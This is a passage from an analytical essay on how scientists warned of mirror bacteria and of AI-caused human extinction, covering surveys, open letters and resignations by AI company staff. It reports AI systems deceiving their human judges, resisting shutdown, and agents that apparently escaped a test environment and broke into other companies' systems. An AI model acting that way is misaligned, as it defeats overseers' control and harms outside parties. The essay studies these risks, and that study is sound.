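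People concerned with existential risk therefore chose the question, paid someone to study it and helped to organise the answer. GESDA's *Science Diplomacy Week 2026 Day 1* (2026), from a Geneva foundation that organises such meetings, reports that participants in a 2026 debate hosted by the World Health Organization discussed who was funding the warnings as well as who had funded the science. That is a reasonable question, but many of the scientists who did the checking would have preferred the opposite answer, and Adamala had a grant to pursue the goal she now opposes.

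The more serious problem is that a funder who looks for catastrophes will also find some that aren't real. Smith says that most strange warnings come to nothing and that perhaps one in a hundred is right. Suppose that figure is correct, and that expert reviewers recognise every real danger but miss the flaw in one out of twenty mistaken arguments. Out of a hundred warnings, the real one and about five mistaken ones would pass review, so a warning that passed would have about a 17 percent chance of being right. That is easily enough to justify not building something, but Esvelt and Relman could still quite possibly be wrong.

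### Statements, but few rules

Support came quickly. In February 2025, at the fiftieth anniversary of the Asilomar conference, participants began collecting signatures for a statement that nobody should create mirror life "unless future research convincingly demonstrates that it would not pose severe risks" (quoted in Think Global Health's *Mirror life*). By April, 96 experts from more than 20 countries had signed. Scientists held further meetings in Paris and Manchester that year. A German biological safety committee agreed with the main findings, and UNESCO's International Bioethics Committee recommended a precautionary worldwide moratorium on making mirror cells.

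In March 2026 the UN Secretary-General's scientific advisory board called the risks of mirror molecules low and those of self-replicating mirror life "extraordinarily high" (UNU, *Scientific Advisory Board Brief on Mirror Biology*). The Sloan Foundation and other large philanthropic funders have said they will not pay for research that leads to a mirror microbe. *'Mirror life is a very, very bad idea'* (Ireland, July 2026) reported that no research group was known to be trying to make one.

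The campaign itself prompted some of this attention. The Mirror Biology Dialogues Fund requested and paid for the workshop on mirror biology that the US National Academies held in September 2025. The statements are also only advice. Filippa Lentzos, who studies science and security at King's College London, told Zadeh that a halt needs "something with teeth". She wants funders and journals to refuse such work, since scientists need both money and publications. This would stop legitimate research but do little about a secret programme.

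The public hardly noticed the warning. Laurie Zoloth, a bioethicist who heard about the danger before publication, had expected an outcry and was shocked when none came. At a large synthetic biology fair in Paris in October 2025, most of the audience at a talk on mirror life had heard little or nothing about it.

### Too remote, or too close?

Andrew Ellington, a synthetic biologist at the University of Texas at Austin, has argued since the warning came out that mirror bacteria would compete badly because they would have less to eat than the natural microbes around them. He told Scientific American (*Creating ‘Mirror Life’ Could Be Disastrous, Scientists Warn*) that they would not survive well. This argument is good for soil, which is crowded with other microbes, but weaker for blood, where an invader would have few competitors. Other critics point out that some sugars on the surface of ordinary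 microbes already come in both mirror-image forms, and that the immune system recognises both. That could make mirror bacteria easier to detect, but it doesn't show that the body could clear an infection.

Ellington also thinks scientists are discussing mirror life 25 years too soon, and asks what useful discoveries they might prevent. He ranks it about 382nd on his list of threats to humanity. Alexander Titus, a member of a US national commission on biotechnology, complains that the discussion distracts from measurable biological threats and is beginning to sound like crying wolf.

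The technical report estimated that someone could plausibly make mirror bacteria in 10 to 30 years. George Church of Harvard, who signed the warning, thinks it might take only a few. Ting Zhu, a molecular biologist at Westlake University in China, says that mirror organisms lie "far beyond the reach of present-day science".

Zhu's main concern is for his own field. He has spent a decade working towards a mirror version of the ribosome, the structure that builds proteins in a cell. He thinks it could make useful drugs more efficiently than ordinary chemistry, and that a working ribosome is still far from a living organism. Adamala would draw the line at mirror ribosomes, and Glass believes that a working one would shorten the 10-to-30-year estimate. Smith doubts that medicine would lose much, because chemists can already make many mirror molecules and most of those in development as drugs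 don't need to be large.

Smith also thinks a line drawn just before the final step would come too late. In 2018 the Chinese scientist He Jiankui announced the birth of gene-edited babies, although most of his colleagues thought nobody should make them. The methods already existed, so the only barrier was a shared norm. An earlier line leaves time to react when someone crosses it, but it also rules out more research that would be useful.

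The rule that compares cost with loss makes the last step easy to decide. Suppose that giving up mirror bacteria would cost 10 billion dollars in lost benefits, and that they could kill all 8 billion people on Earth. At 10 million dollars per death, a halt would be worthwhile if it removed a one in 8 million chance of that outcome. The halt would therefore make sense even if Ellington is right that the danger is remote. But a loss that large would also seem to justify banning mirror ribosomes, wholly artificial cells and much ordinary chemistry, so the rule doesn't help people choose between them. To do that, they need to know how much closer each technology would bring a living mirror cell, and Zhu and Glass disagree about this.

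### Why so many scientists agreed so soon

The response to the 2024 warning is usually explained by three facts: the organism doesn't exist, few careers depend on it, and the warning came from insiders. The first two were also true in 1992, when the Purdue chemists gave much the same warning and nobody acted on it. They may explain why hardly anyone resisted in 2024, but not why people listened. By then chemists had made larger mirror molecules and biologists had come closer to building cells from scratch, so the danger no longer seemed purely theoretical. Researchers had also had funding to spend several years checking the danger.

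The insiders did more to make the warning credible than to discover the danger. Many people at the 2019 meeting knew how to build cells, but they missed the danger because it depended on immunology and ecology. Esvelt came to the question from biosecurity. But when Adamala and Glass publicly turned against a project they had wanted to pursue, critics could hardly accuse them of not understanding it or of protecting their funding. Publishing as a group of 38, including two Nobel laureates, also meant that no one had to speak first, which Caviola and colleagues found to be the hardest part.

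The long list of names is weaker evidence about the danger itself. Scientists who remained unconvinced had no reason to sign, and the group recruited new members while writing the paper.

Agreement was also easier because the warning came early. No company was selling mirror bacteria the way DuPont was selling CFCs, and nobody had spent billions on a machine that a review might delay. Governments have occasionally banned technologies at this stage. In the late 1970s, the United States and the Soviet Union both signed a treaty against using the weather and other natural processes as weapons, long before anyone could do so effectively. Most of the scientists who endorsed a halt on mirror bacteria gave up only a distant ambition. Scientists still disagree about halting work on mirror ribosomes, which would force Zhu's laboratory to abandon a decade of work.

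## AI researchers and the warning of human extinction

The biologists who had hoped to build mirror bacteria gave up the idea within about a year of hearing the case against it. AI researchers have heard warnings about their work since before the field had a name, and still disagree about whether to believe them.

### From Turing to *Superintelligence*

In a 1951 lecture, the British mathematician Alan Turing said that thinking machines would soon outstrip human abilities and that we should expect them to take control at some stage. He had admitted a year earlier that he had no very convincing arguments for his views on machine intelligence, but he thought conjectures were useful as long as nobody confused them with proven facts.

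His wartime colleague I. J. Good argued in 1965 that a machine that surpassed people at every intellectual task could design an even better machine, since designing machines is itself an intellectual task. This would lead to an "intelligence explosion". Good thought the first machine to surpass people in this way would be the last invention they ever needed to make, "provided that the machine is docile enough" to tell them how to control it.

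For decades hardly anyone studied how to meet that condition. *From Turing's Speculations to an Academic Discipline* (Burden, Clarke and Whittlestone, 2023) describes nearly everything written before 2000 as speculation. In 1993 the science-fiction writer Vernor Vinge warned that runaway machine intelligence might cause human extinction. The inventor Ray Kurzweil expected runaway machine intelligence in 2045 and looked forward to it. The astronomer Martin Rees, who later founded the Cambridge centre for existential risk with Price and others, placed both men at or beyond the edge of the "visionary fringe".

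The people who turned the speculation into a detailed argument also worked outside mainstream AI research. In 2000 Eliezer Yudkowsky, a self-taught writer, founded an institute to build a safe superintelligence, and only later focused on the dangers of building one. In 2003 Bostrom imagined a superintelligent machine whose only goal was to make paperclips. It would turn the Earth into a paperclip factory and stop anyone from interfering, because interference would mean fewer paperclips.

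Bostrom's 2014 book *Superintelligence* brought these ideas to a wide audience. In Burden and colleagues' summary, Bostrom argues that a sudden improvement in AI will at some point produce a system able to dominate the rest of the world. Such a system would be dangerous with almost any goal, because it could pursue nearly any goal better if it had more resources and nobody could switch it off. Bostrom calls this instrumental convergence. Building such a system would therefore end in catastrophe unless its designers were very careful.

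Some of the best objections came from people who took the danger seriously. Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher, pointed out that a new technology usually follows a slightly worse version, so a sudden leap is unlikely. Ben Garfinkel compared the argument about goals to a bad argument about aeroplanes. Most possible combinations of open and closed windows leave at least one open, but we can't infer from this that real aeroplanes fly with open windows, because engineers choose to close them all. Burden and colleagues think the case for worry remains plausible, since gradual progress could also end badly and nobody yet knows how to choose an AI system's goals as reliably as an engineer closes a window.

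### What one researcher remembers

David Krueger, a machine-learning researcher, believes he was the second person to enter the field largely out of fear that AI could cause human extinction. In 2013 he began a master's degree at the University of Montreal, a leading centre for deep learning, the method of training many-layered neural networks behind most of today's AI. He thought his colleagues might have good reasons not to worry, but found that most had never considered the question. When someone asked over drinks what would happen once machines surpassed people, Krueger said that AI would probably eat the Earth, and the others looked at him as if he were crazy.

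By his account, *Superintelligence* turned this indifference into hostility. AI researchers resented what they saw as ignorant speculation, and he thinks they discussed it only because press coverage made them defend themselves. An email argument in his research group ran to 66 replies, 11 of them from his supervisor Yoshua Bengio, who blamed the alarm on people reading too much science fiction. Stuart Russell, co-author of the standard AI textbook, had begun voicing similar concerns in 2013, but many deep-learning researchers dismissed him as representing an outdated approach.

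From about 2016, AI researchers became more polite about the warning. A widely read paper on practical safety problems and a workshop at a major conference made AI safety a legitimate topic, in a version that left out extinction. When Krueger told strangers at conferences that he was trying to stop AI from killing everyone, they would say that was cool and describe their own research. In 2021 and 2022, established professors began anxiously asking him what they should do.

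This is one participant's memory of how other people came to share his view. Burden and colleagues confirm that publicity and money came after Bostrom's book and the rise of deep learning. But they trace ideas rather than attitudes, and they also want the field to grow, so they can't confirm how Krueger's colleagues treated him.

Surveys are a better check, and they suggest the hostility was less widespread. In 2016 AI Impacts, a research group in Berkeley, polled researchers who had published at two leading conferences. The median respondent gave human-level AI a 5 percent chance of an "extremely bad" outcome, such as human extinction. *AI Research Considerations for Human Existential Safety (ARCHES)* (Critch and Krueger, 2020) reports that 48 percent wanted society to give more priority to reducing the risks of AI, and only 12 percent wanted less. The people who mocked Krueger may have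 been a confident minority, or they may have kept their doubts to themselves. The second explanation is believable because machine-learning authors in a later study by Caviola and colleagues feared criticism for raising unlikely but severe risks.

### Alignment without extinction

Krueger thinks researchers finally accepted AI alignment because it was useful. A language model such as GPT-3, which OpenAI released in 2020, learns to predict the next word. If a user types a question, the model may continue with a list of similar questions instead of answering, because many web pages contain such lists. One remedy is to have people rate the model's answers, train a second model to predict the ratings, and adjust the first model until the second predicts high ratings for its answers. Such methods, called reward modelling, helped turn language models into products people would pay for.

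Krueger says that within a few years, researchers who had called alignment a non-problem came to regard it as a central technical problem, though still not as a threat to human existence. Similarly, DuPont had become more willing to accept limits on CFCs once it could profit from substitutes.

As the concern spread, its focus changed. Researchers such as Krueger had wanted to know how anyone could be sure of a system more capable than its overseers, while developers of language models mainly needed to know whether users liked the answers. Training a system to win approval can make the first problem worse, because the system may learn to mislead the people who judge it. Burden and colleagues expect such deception to become more dangerous as systems improve. Krueger, who did early work on reward modelling, says he insisted that a research agenda he helped write mention this limitation. He also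 found it increasingly hard to tell safety research from research that simply made AI more capable.

Burden and colleagues welcome the turn towards experiments, which let researchers test ideas that had only been theoretical. Krueger accepts that there was progress, but worries that alignment could improve enough to make AI very useful but not enough to make it safe.

Later surveys fit his claim that alignment and extinction became separate concerns. Support for giving safety research more priority rose from just under half of researchers in 2016 to 68 percent in *Ethics and Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (2021), and was 70 percent in the poll by Grace, Stewart and colleagues (2024). Some of the rise to 68 percent may be due to wording, since the 2021 paper defined AI safety broadly enough to include making systems more robust. Over the same period, researchers' median estimate of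 the chance of an extremely bad outcome stayed at 5 percent. That doesn't rule out the change of mood Krueger noticed. Many people choose round numbers, so a large group could move from 5 to 20 percent, or from 1 to 5, without shifting the median.

### Twenty-two words

In March 2023 an open letter called for a six-month moratorium on training AI systems more powerful than GPT-4. On 30 May the Center for AI Safety, a non-profit in San Francisco, published a one-sentence text that Krueger says he initiated. It stated that reducing "the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority" alongside risks such as pandemics and nuclear war.

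The introduction to the Center for AI Safety's *Statement on AI Risk* says that people can find it hard to voice concern about the most severe risks, and that the statement was meant to show them how many others shared that concern. That aim directly addresses the problem Caviola and colleagues studied, in which each expert waits for someone else to speak first.

The signatories included Bengio, who had changed his mind, and Geoffrey Hinton, another pioneer of deep learning. Russell and the nuclear winter researcher Alan Robock also signed. The heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic signed too, but the Center for AI Safety's *AI Extinction Statement Press Release* (2023) noted that no leaders from Meta had.

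The statement gave no probability, date or remedy, so people who agreed on little else could sign it. Critics saw this as a weakness. *Is Avoiding Extinction from AI Really an Urgent Priority?* (2023) asked why the statement singled out extinction, and whether the signatories really thought existing systems or their immediate successors might kill everyone. If so, it argued, the company leaders among them should shut down their data centres at once.

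That doesn't follow if the danger is some way off, but the comparison with earlier warnings is awkward for the companies. Berg and his colleagues stopped the experiments that worried them, while the heads of the AI companies signed the statement and kept training larger models. This makes their signatures hard to interpret as evidence. Admitting that their product might be catastrophic seems to go against their interests, but it also advertises how powerful the product could become. Bengio's signature is more informative, because he had argued the opposite in front of his own students.

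Agreement with the sentence also depends on who is asked. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) reports that 70 percent of 1,001 American voters agreed with it in July 2023, compared with about 40 percent of 273 Harvard undergraduates in 2024.

### Does talk of extinction distract from present harms?

Other academics thought the warnings were doing damage. Two weeks before the statement, Mittelstadt and Wachter (2023), of the Oxford Internet Institute, complained that science fiction was being presented as science, although experts had been warning for years about harms that AI was already causing. In June, Nature's editorial *Stop talking about tomorrow’s AI doomsday when AI poses risks today* took up this argument and gave two main reasons for it. Portraying AI as all-powerful, it argued, encourages countries to race to build it, which brings in investment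 and weakens the case for regulating technology companies. The portrayal also lets a small and homogeneous group of executives and technologists dominate the debate, at the expense of people whom AI is already harming.

*Nature* had once taken a different line, calling concerns about AI legitimate in an editorial. BioEdge's *Artificial concerns?* recounts that the journal was responding to an American think tank, which in 2016 had given its mocking "Luddite award" to a group of people worried about AI, including Elon Musk and Stephen Hawking.

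Price and Connelly (2023) replied within a month in *Nature and the Machines*, which Price later developed into the paper that proposed the slogan "big bang, low bar". He argues that this principle puts the burden of proof on those who dismiss a danger, so *Nature* needed a very strong case and could not have assembled the expertise to make one. Yet it wrote of "fearmongering narratives" and questioned the motives of scientists as eminent as Russell.

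Price suggests the rate of serious accidents in commercial aviation, about one in 10 million flights, as a very crude upper limit on acceptable risk. The median researcher's estimate of 5 percent is half a million times higher. He therefore thinks the objection about Pascal's mugging does not apply, since nobody is asking for action on a tiny probability.

Price is right that an editorial could not establish that the danger was negligible. But *Nature*'s two reasons concern the effects of the warnings, and they could be sound even if the danger were real. Fear of powerful AI has encouraged people to build it, a problem that arguments about the burden of proof don't address. OpenAI's founders set it up in 2015 partly because they worried about who would develop advanced AI and how safely, and it became one of the leading companies developing it.

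The claim that warnings of extinction distract from AI's present harms is easier to test. Hoes and Gilardi (2025), in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, ran three online experiments with more than 10,000 people in the United States and Britain. They showed some participants headlines about AI as a threat to human existence and others headlines about its present harms or its benefits, then asked everyone how much various risks worried them. The headlines about the threat to human existence increased concern about catastrophe but did not reduce concern about harms such as bias and misinformation. Participants remained more worried about these harms than about catastrophe.

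So people can worry more about one risk without worrying less about another, at least just after reading a headline. But money, laboratory time and places at a summit are limited, and the experiments did not measure how governments or funders divide them. Price concedes that choices have to be made, but thinks that people who study near and distant risks together will make better ones. Brauner and Chan, in *AI Poses Doomsday Risks*, add that work on present problems could help to prevent extinction. This seems likely for some of that work, such as finding out why a model gives a particular answer, but less likely for disputes over copyright.

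### What researchers say when asked

For its 2023 survey, AI Impacts wrote to about 20,000 researchers who had published in six leading conferences and journals, and offered many of them $50 to take part. The invitation described the topic as the future of AI progress and did not mention risk. AI Impacts' *FAQ* puts the response rate at 15 percent.

The survey asked about extinction in several ways. One group gave the probability that future AI advances would cause "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species". Their median answer was 5 percent, but a minority gave very high figures, which raised the mean to 16.2 percent. Another group, chosen at random, considered only cases where people could not control the AI. Their median was 10 percent, even though this is only one way AI could cause the same disaster and so can't be more likely than all the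 ways combined.

Many respondents, then, do not have a settled probability in mind, and their answers depend partly on how the question is worded. AI Impacts also mentions an experiment by Karger and colleagues in which people's estimates of extinction risk fell by a factor of nearly a million after they saw examples of rare events, such as being killed by lightning, and answered in the form "1 in X". Katja Grace, who leads the AI Impacts surveys, doubts that her respondents made such a large mistake. Someone who believed the chance was one in a million would be more likely to enter 0 or 1 percent than 5.

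Thomas Dietterich, a former president of the main American AI association, declined to take part in the survey. He said in Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks* that many of the questions took the perspective of people who already believed in an existential threat. If many sceptics refused for this reason, the results would be too high. Grace replies that 95 percent of those who answered one question finished the survey. The median was also 5 percent among respondents who had given the subject little or no thought, so a high turnout of enthusiasts does not explain that figure.

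In mid-2024, O’Donovan, Gurakan and colleagues at University College London asked AI researchers "What one thing most worries you about AI?" instead of asking them for probabilities. They invited 99,516 researchers who had published AI papers and analysed 4,260 replies. *What are AI researchers worried about?* (2026) reports that only 3.4 percent of answers mentioned existential risk. Malicious use was the most common worry, at 10.6 percent. The survey also found that 87 percent of the researchers thought AI's benefits outweighed or balanced its risks.

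O'Donovan and colleagues present this as a corrective to surveys like Grace's, but both results could be accurate. A researcher who gives extinction a 5 percent chance may still worry most about misinformation, which is already here. The 3.4 percent figure leaves out related answers. Adding the categories for alignment and control, advanced AI, general safety and human disempowerment still brings the total to only 12 percent at most, since some answers fell into more than one category.

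| Survey | Who answered | Question | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI Impacts, 2016 | 352 conference authors (21% of those invited) | Chance of an "extremely bad" outcome | Median 5% |
| AI Impacts, 2022 | 738 conference authors (17%) | The same | Median 5% |
| AI Impacts, 2023 | 2,778 authors (15%) | Chance of extinction or similar disempowerment, in three versions | Medians of 5%, 5% and 10% |
| O’Donovan and colleagues, 2024 | 4,260 authors (4%) | Greatest single worry | 3.4% named existential risk |

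The answers may already be out of date. Tech Brew's *AI researchers are split on how AI will impact society* (2025) notes that the London team finished before companies released reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering.

A more recent survey, *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (June 2026), polled 272 experts from various countries. They chose the three risks, out of 24, that most concerned them for 2025 to 2030. Weapons and cyberattacks came first, chosen by 26.8 percent, followed by the centralisation of power and disinformation. Even the leading concern got only about twice the 12.5 percent that random choices would have produced. Because the survey covered only five years, it is a poor guide to what experts think about extinction, which many of them would expect later, if at all.

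### Are the sceptics uninformed?

Field (2025), in *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?*, offers an explanation for the disagreement. He emailed 1,090 people, mainly authors of conference papers, and 111 took part. Most of them knew little about ideas that AI safety researchers consider basic. For instance, 63 percent had never heard of instrumental convergence or knew only the name. (Field's abstract states that just 21 percent had heard of it, but this is the share who knew it fairly well or better.)

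The less people knew about such ideas, the less worried they tended to be. Among those familiar with "scalable oversight" (supervising systems more capable than their supervisors), 15 percent agreed that we can always turn off an AI that behaves badly, compared with 41 percent of the rest. Field suggests that some scepticism comes from not knowing the research rather than rejecting it.

The link is weak, however. The correlation between knowing about instrumental convergence and thinking that people overstate catastrophic risks was −0.23, so differences in one account for only about 5 percent of the differences in the other. Fewer than a dozen respondents were professional AI safety researchers, but they were better informed and far more worried than the other respondents and may have produced much of the correlation.

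The worry could also come first, because people who are already worried have more reason to read about the subject. Believers in astrology presumably know more astrological terms than astronomers do, but nobody would conclude that astronomers are sceptical because they don't know the terms.

Field's experiment is the best test of his explanation. He gave each participant one of four short passages to read. Three were warnings, including one by Russell, and the fourth was a news article that did not mention extinction. If ignorance were the main cause of scepticism, the warnings should have made people more concerned. Concern rose slightly, but the change was too small to distinguish from chance. Only 87 people reached this part of the survey, and five minutes of reading can't teach someone a field, so the experiment could have missed a modest effect. Grace's larger sample provides similar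 evidence. People who had thought a lot about the social effects of very advanced AI gave probabilities of extinction that were similar to, or only somewhat higher than, those given by people who hadn't.

### The sceptics' reasons

Many of Field's respondents doubted that today's methods could produce a dangerous machine. "The current approach does not lead to general AI at all!" one wrote. Another complained that the reading merely extrapolated a trend, and that the same reasoning about computer chips would eventually predict transistors too small for physics to allow. That is a fair criticism of any forecast based only on a trend. But Burden and colleagues note that some of these trends have held while the size of models or the computing power used to train them grew more than ten-million-fold, so a sceptic also has to explain why they would stop soon. Reasoning models have weakened a related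 objection, that language models cannot reason well enough to produce new knowledge.

Others expected powerful AI but saw no reason for it to harm people. One respondent argued that intelligence and autonomy are separate, and that language models have "no intrinsic motivations or objectives". Bostrom also separates intelligence from goals, but he concludes that a very intelligent machine could have any goal, while this respondent concludes that it need not have one. Burden and colleagues cite an economic reply from the writer Gwern Branwen, who argues that companies will build systems that pursue goals because such systems will be more useful, even if nothing forces companies to build them. Companies now sell AI agents that carry out long tasks with little supervision, though this does not settle whether such agents would resist their operators.

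About a third of respondents thought that people could always switch off an AI that misbehaved. In a 2015 paper, Nate Soares and colleagues examined this idea for a system that weighs the consequences of its actions. If the system places too low a value on being switched off, it will resist. If the value is too high, it will provoke its operators into switching it off. If it is exactly indifferent, it has reason to take large gambles, because it loses nothing by being stopped after a failure. This is a difficulty for machines that choose their actions in this way, but it may not apply to others.

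Another group thought the warnings were about the wrong catastrophe. One respondent was less concerned about evil AI than about "evil corporations using AI in unethical ways". A second feared slow damage from fake news, inequality and autonomous weapons. Some researchers who study existential risk have similar worries, including that AI could make nuclear war more likely or leave people less able to make sensible decisions together.

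This may help to explain an odd result in Field's survey. Seventy-seven percent agreed that technical researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks, and 43 percent agreed that people generally overstate those risks, so at least about a fifth must have agreed with both. A person can consistently believe that AI could do enormous harm and that most talk of extinction exaggerates the danger.

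## Warnings by staff of AI companies

Among AI researchers, only those at the leading companies see unreleased systems and internal test results, so a warning from one of them might tell the public something new. But their contracts limit what they can reveal, and many own shares in the company they would be criticising. Since 2023 some have spoken out anyway, often while resigning.

### Four departures and a letter

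Geoffrey Hinton left Google in May 2023 to talk freely about the risks of AI. He had thought general AI was decades away, but now expected it sooner. A year later Jan Leike, who co-led OpenAI's work on controlling superintelligent systems, resigned and wrote that safety had "taken a backseat to shiny products". In February 2026 Mrinank Sharma left Anthropic's safeguards team, warning that "the world is in peril".

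On 8 September 2026 Jacob Coxon, aged 27, resigned from Anthropic in seven posts on X. He had spent three years at OpenAI and Anthropic working on pretraining, the first and largest stage of building a language model. He wrote that the two companies were "racing straight to self-improving superintelligence and gambling with our lives". *Why did this AI doomer moment break the internet* (Lichtenberg, 2026) points out that more senior people had been saying much the same for three years to far smaller audiences.

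| Date | Warning | Reach |
|---|---|---|
| May 2023 | Hinton leaves Google | Worldwide press coverage |
| May 2024 | Leike leaves OpenAI | 6.1 million views |
| February 2026 | Sharma leaves Anthropic | About 1 million views in two days |
| July 2026 | Staff letter, "Pacing the Frontier" | 1,134 signatures on the first day |
| September 2026 | Coxon leaves Anthropic | Over 100 million views within days |

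The blogger paddo (2026) reported in *I Agree With Jacob* that Coxon's count had reached 169 million views by 13 September. A view means only that a post appeared on somebody's screen, so the number of people who read the argument will be much smaller. Even so, the gap between Coxon's count and Leike's is too wide for careless counting to explain.

### What the July letter asked for

The letter came out a week after OpenAI disclosed that some of its AI agents had escaped a test environment and broken into other companies' systems. It asked the US government to support an international effort to develop the tools needed to "deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development", in which AI systems build their own successors. It did not ask any company to slow down yet.

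akrolsmir (2026), in *Pacing the Frontier*, saved a copy of the list of signatories on the first day. It included 533 people from Anthropic, 330 from OpenAI, 191 from Google and 62 from Meta. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, signed, as did the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta AI. So did Coxon and Leike, who by then worked at Anthropic. The total had risen to 1,324 when Willison (2026) wrote about the letter on 2 August.

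OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, told reporters that his company had helped to shape the statement's wording, according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026). Peter Wildeford, of the AI Policy Network, who had talked to many of the signatories, said they did not want a pause. Nolan (2026), in *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*, quotes him as saying that they were still concerned about how the technology was advancing. Employees risked little by signing a statement that their bosses supported, yet 267 of the first 1,134 signatories withheld their names. Some may value their privacy, but the number suggests that many staff felt uneasy even about a warning their employers had approved.

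Employees also learn from joint letters what people at rival companies think. Earlier in 2026, staff at Google and OpenAI signed a letter urging limits on military uses of AI. They accused the government of playing the companies off against each other. "That strategy only works if none of us know where the others stand," they wrote, as quoted in TechRadar's *Hundreds of Google and OpenAI employees sign open letter*.

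### Why no company wants to slow down alone

The signatories of "Pacing the Frontier" blamed "intense competitive pressure", and Axios describes their position as a prisoner's dilemma. In this situation, each side does better by refusing to cooperate, whatever the other does, although both would be better off if they cooperated. Suppose that two companies each value the survival of humanity at 100 points and winning the market at 10, or 5 each if they share it. The chance of catastrophe is 10 percent if both race, 6 percent if one races and 2 percent if both slow down. Multiplying each company's points by the chance of survival gives these scores:

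| | The other company races | The other company slows down |
|---|---|---|
| We race | 94.5 | 103.4 |
| We slow down | 94.0 | 102.9 |

Racing scores half a point more in either column, so both companies race and get 94.5 each, when each could have had 102.9. A law that bound them both would make both better off. *"I am the Hoax Buster," Trump says of AI safety fears* (Stan, 2026) reports that President Trump asked in September why the heads of AI companies would ever want to be regulated. Escaping the race would be one reason, though an established company may also welcome rules that smaller rivals can't afford to follow.

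A small change in the payoffs removes the dilemma, however. If winning the market is worth 8 points instead of 10, each company does better by slowing down, whatever its rival does. An executive who believes in a large risk and still refuses to slow down alone must therefore either value winning very highly or think that slowing down alone would barely reduce the risk. Executives usually give the second reason, because they expect rivals, especially in China, to carry on.

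### What Coxon's colleagues confirmed

Current employees began agreeing with Coxon in public within hours. Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, put the chance that AI would kill all humans within the next decade at more than 10 percent. He believed that Anthropic was trying its best, but wrote that "we do not yet have a plan to solve alignment for superintelligence". Zeteo's *The AI Apocalypse?* (2026), which collected such posts, shows that Hubinger's had 40.2 million views. Joe Benton, a safety researcher at Anthropic, called Coxon's account "broadly accurate". Jason Wolfe of OpenAI called the pace of progress "frankly terrifying" but gave no probability of extinction.

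These replies are good evidence for one of Coxon's claims, that people who build AI sincerely believe it could kill everyone, but much weaker evidence that it will. Neither Coxon nor Hubinger published a measurement or a new argument that outsiders could check. Hubinger's figure is at least double the 5 percent that the typical researcher gave AI Impacts, and he expects the danger within ten years. He may know more than the typical researcher, but people who already think AI is dangerous are more likely to take a job making it safe.

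Hubinger's admission that Anthropic has no plan is more informative than the probability he gave, because he is among the people best placed to know and the admission embarrasses his employer. Anna Wang, also at Anthropic, wrote more narrowly that nobody yet had a viable scientific plan for the risks of AI that improves itself.

### From "hoax" to guardrails

Politicians responded within about two days. Senator Ted Cruz, a Texas Republican, called the risk "scary as hell". Bernie Sanders, an independent from Vermont, said he would soon introduce a bill to pause AI development and ban superintelligence. In Britain, a former Treasury minister called for an international treaty. Lichtenberg notes that no earlier warning by company staff had drawn such a quick response from both American parties.

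President Trump dismissed such warnings. On 14 September he posted that he was "the Hoax Buster" and that one hoax was the idea that AI would "take over, consume, and destroy the World". RTL Today's *'I am the hoax buster'* (2026) reports that he compared these fears to warnings about climate change. ABC News' *Trump calls AI risks a 'hoax,' says there is a 'SICK conspiracy'* (2026) reports that he also alleged a "SICK conspiracy" against AI and data centres, and claimed that he was a sufficient guardrail himself.

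Reuters' *Trump says AI risks can be managed, signals openness to guardrails* (2026) reports that in November Trump did not mind guardrails as long as they did not leave the United States far behind China. This was milder than his "hoax" posts of 14 September, but similar to his position the day before them. *Trump warns against slowing down AI* (Duster, 2026) reports that on 13 September he opposed slowing AI down but accepted some guardrails. He objected to falling behind China throughout.

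### Why did this warning spread?

The simpler of Lichtenberg's two explanations is that the public was already angry with the industry. When Hinton left Google, hardly anyone had an opinion about data centres. Polls found that Americans turned against them in February and March 2026, about when Sharma resigned. By September, 64 percent of people in a Reuters/Ipsos survey thought building them rapidly was not a good thing, and 77 percent worried about electricity prices. In other polls, at least 71 percent opposed a local data centre, more than opposed a nuclear plant. The governors of Texas and Pennsylvania, one from each party, had both welcomed data centres and then moved to restrict them.

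The dates fit, but people can be angry about their electricity bills without fearing extinction. Other things had also changed: AI systems had misbehaved in ways that made the news that summer, and Coxon accused two famous companies by name, with senior colleagues backing him up. Five warnings are too few to show how much each of these factors mattered.

The other explanation is what the economist Timur Kuran and the legal scholar Cass Sunstein call an availability cascade. People tend to judge how likely a danger is by how easily examples come to mind. Hearing about a danger often makes it seem more plausible, so people talk about it more, and others then hear about it more often. Concern for reputation can strengthen the cascade, because people may repeat a popular fear, or keep their doubts to themselves, to avoid looking callous.

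A related model, the information cascade, shows that this can happen even if everyone is rational. Suppose people announce in turn whether they think a danger is real, and each person's own research has a two in three chance of being right. If the first two both say yes, a third person whose research found no danger is outnumbered two to one and should go along. So should everyone who follows, which means that later announcements add no information. If the first two disagree, their announcements cancel out and the next two decide. The crowd ends up wrong one time in five, however large it grows. If 101 people instead decided separately and then voted, the majority would be wrong less than one time in a thousand.

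A hundred million views does not mean that a hundred million people formed their own opinions. The early replies to Coxon are stronger evidence than the later ones, but even Hubinger and Benton may not have reached their views independently, since they work for the same company and have presumably discussed the subject for years.

Neither explanation bears on whether Coxon is right. Resentment of data centres can draw attention to a true warning or a false one, and Kuran and Sunstein's theory applies to both. The small audiences for Leike's and Sharma's warnings weren't evidence against them either. Judging Coxon's claim requires evidence about what AI systems can do. According to *New warnings about the risks of AI to humanity* (Veiga, 2026), the 2026 International AI Safety Report found early signs of some relevant abilities, but not at levels that could enable a loss of control. The safety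 report called the likelihood and timing of the risk "unusually ambiguous".

### Is alarm good for business?

A common objection is that AI companies talk about extinction to make their products seem all-powerful. *'Gambling with our lives'* (Associated Press, 2026) reports that Coxon anticipated this and wrote that the fears were not a "marketing stunt". Drake Thomas, who works at Anthropic, said he would burn his shares "to the ground in a heartbeat" for a 1 percent better chance of survival. Robert O'Callahan, a Google engineer who signed the July letter, believes everyone he knows who signed it is sincere. He suspects that people look for hidden motives partly because the alternative is frightening (*Thoughts on 'Pacing The Frontier'*, 2026).

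Nobody can take Thomas up on his offer, so it proves little. But the objection that these warnings are advertising doesn't explain where the fear came from, since Turing, Good and Yudkowsky had all written about machines escaping control before any of these companies existed. The objection also fits some speakers better than others. People who publicly say their employer is behaving irresponsibly are unlikely to be advertising for it, especially if they have just resigned.

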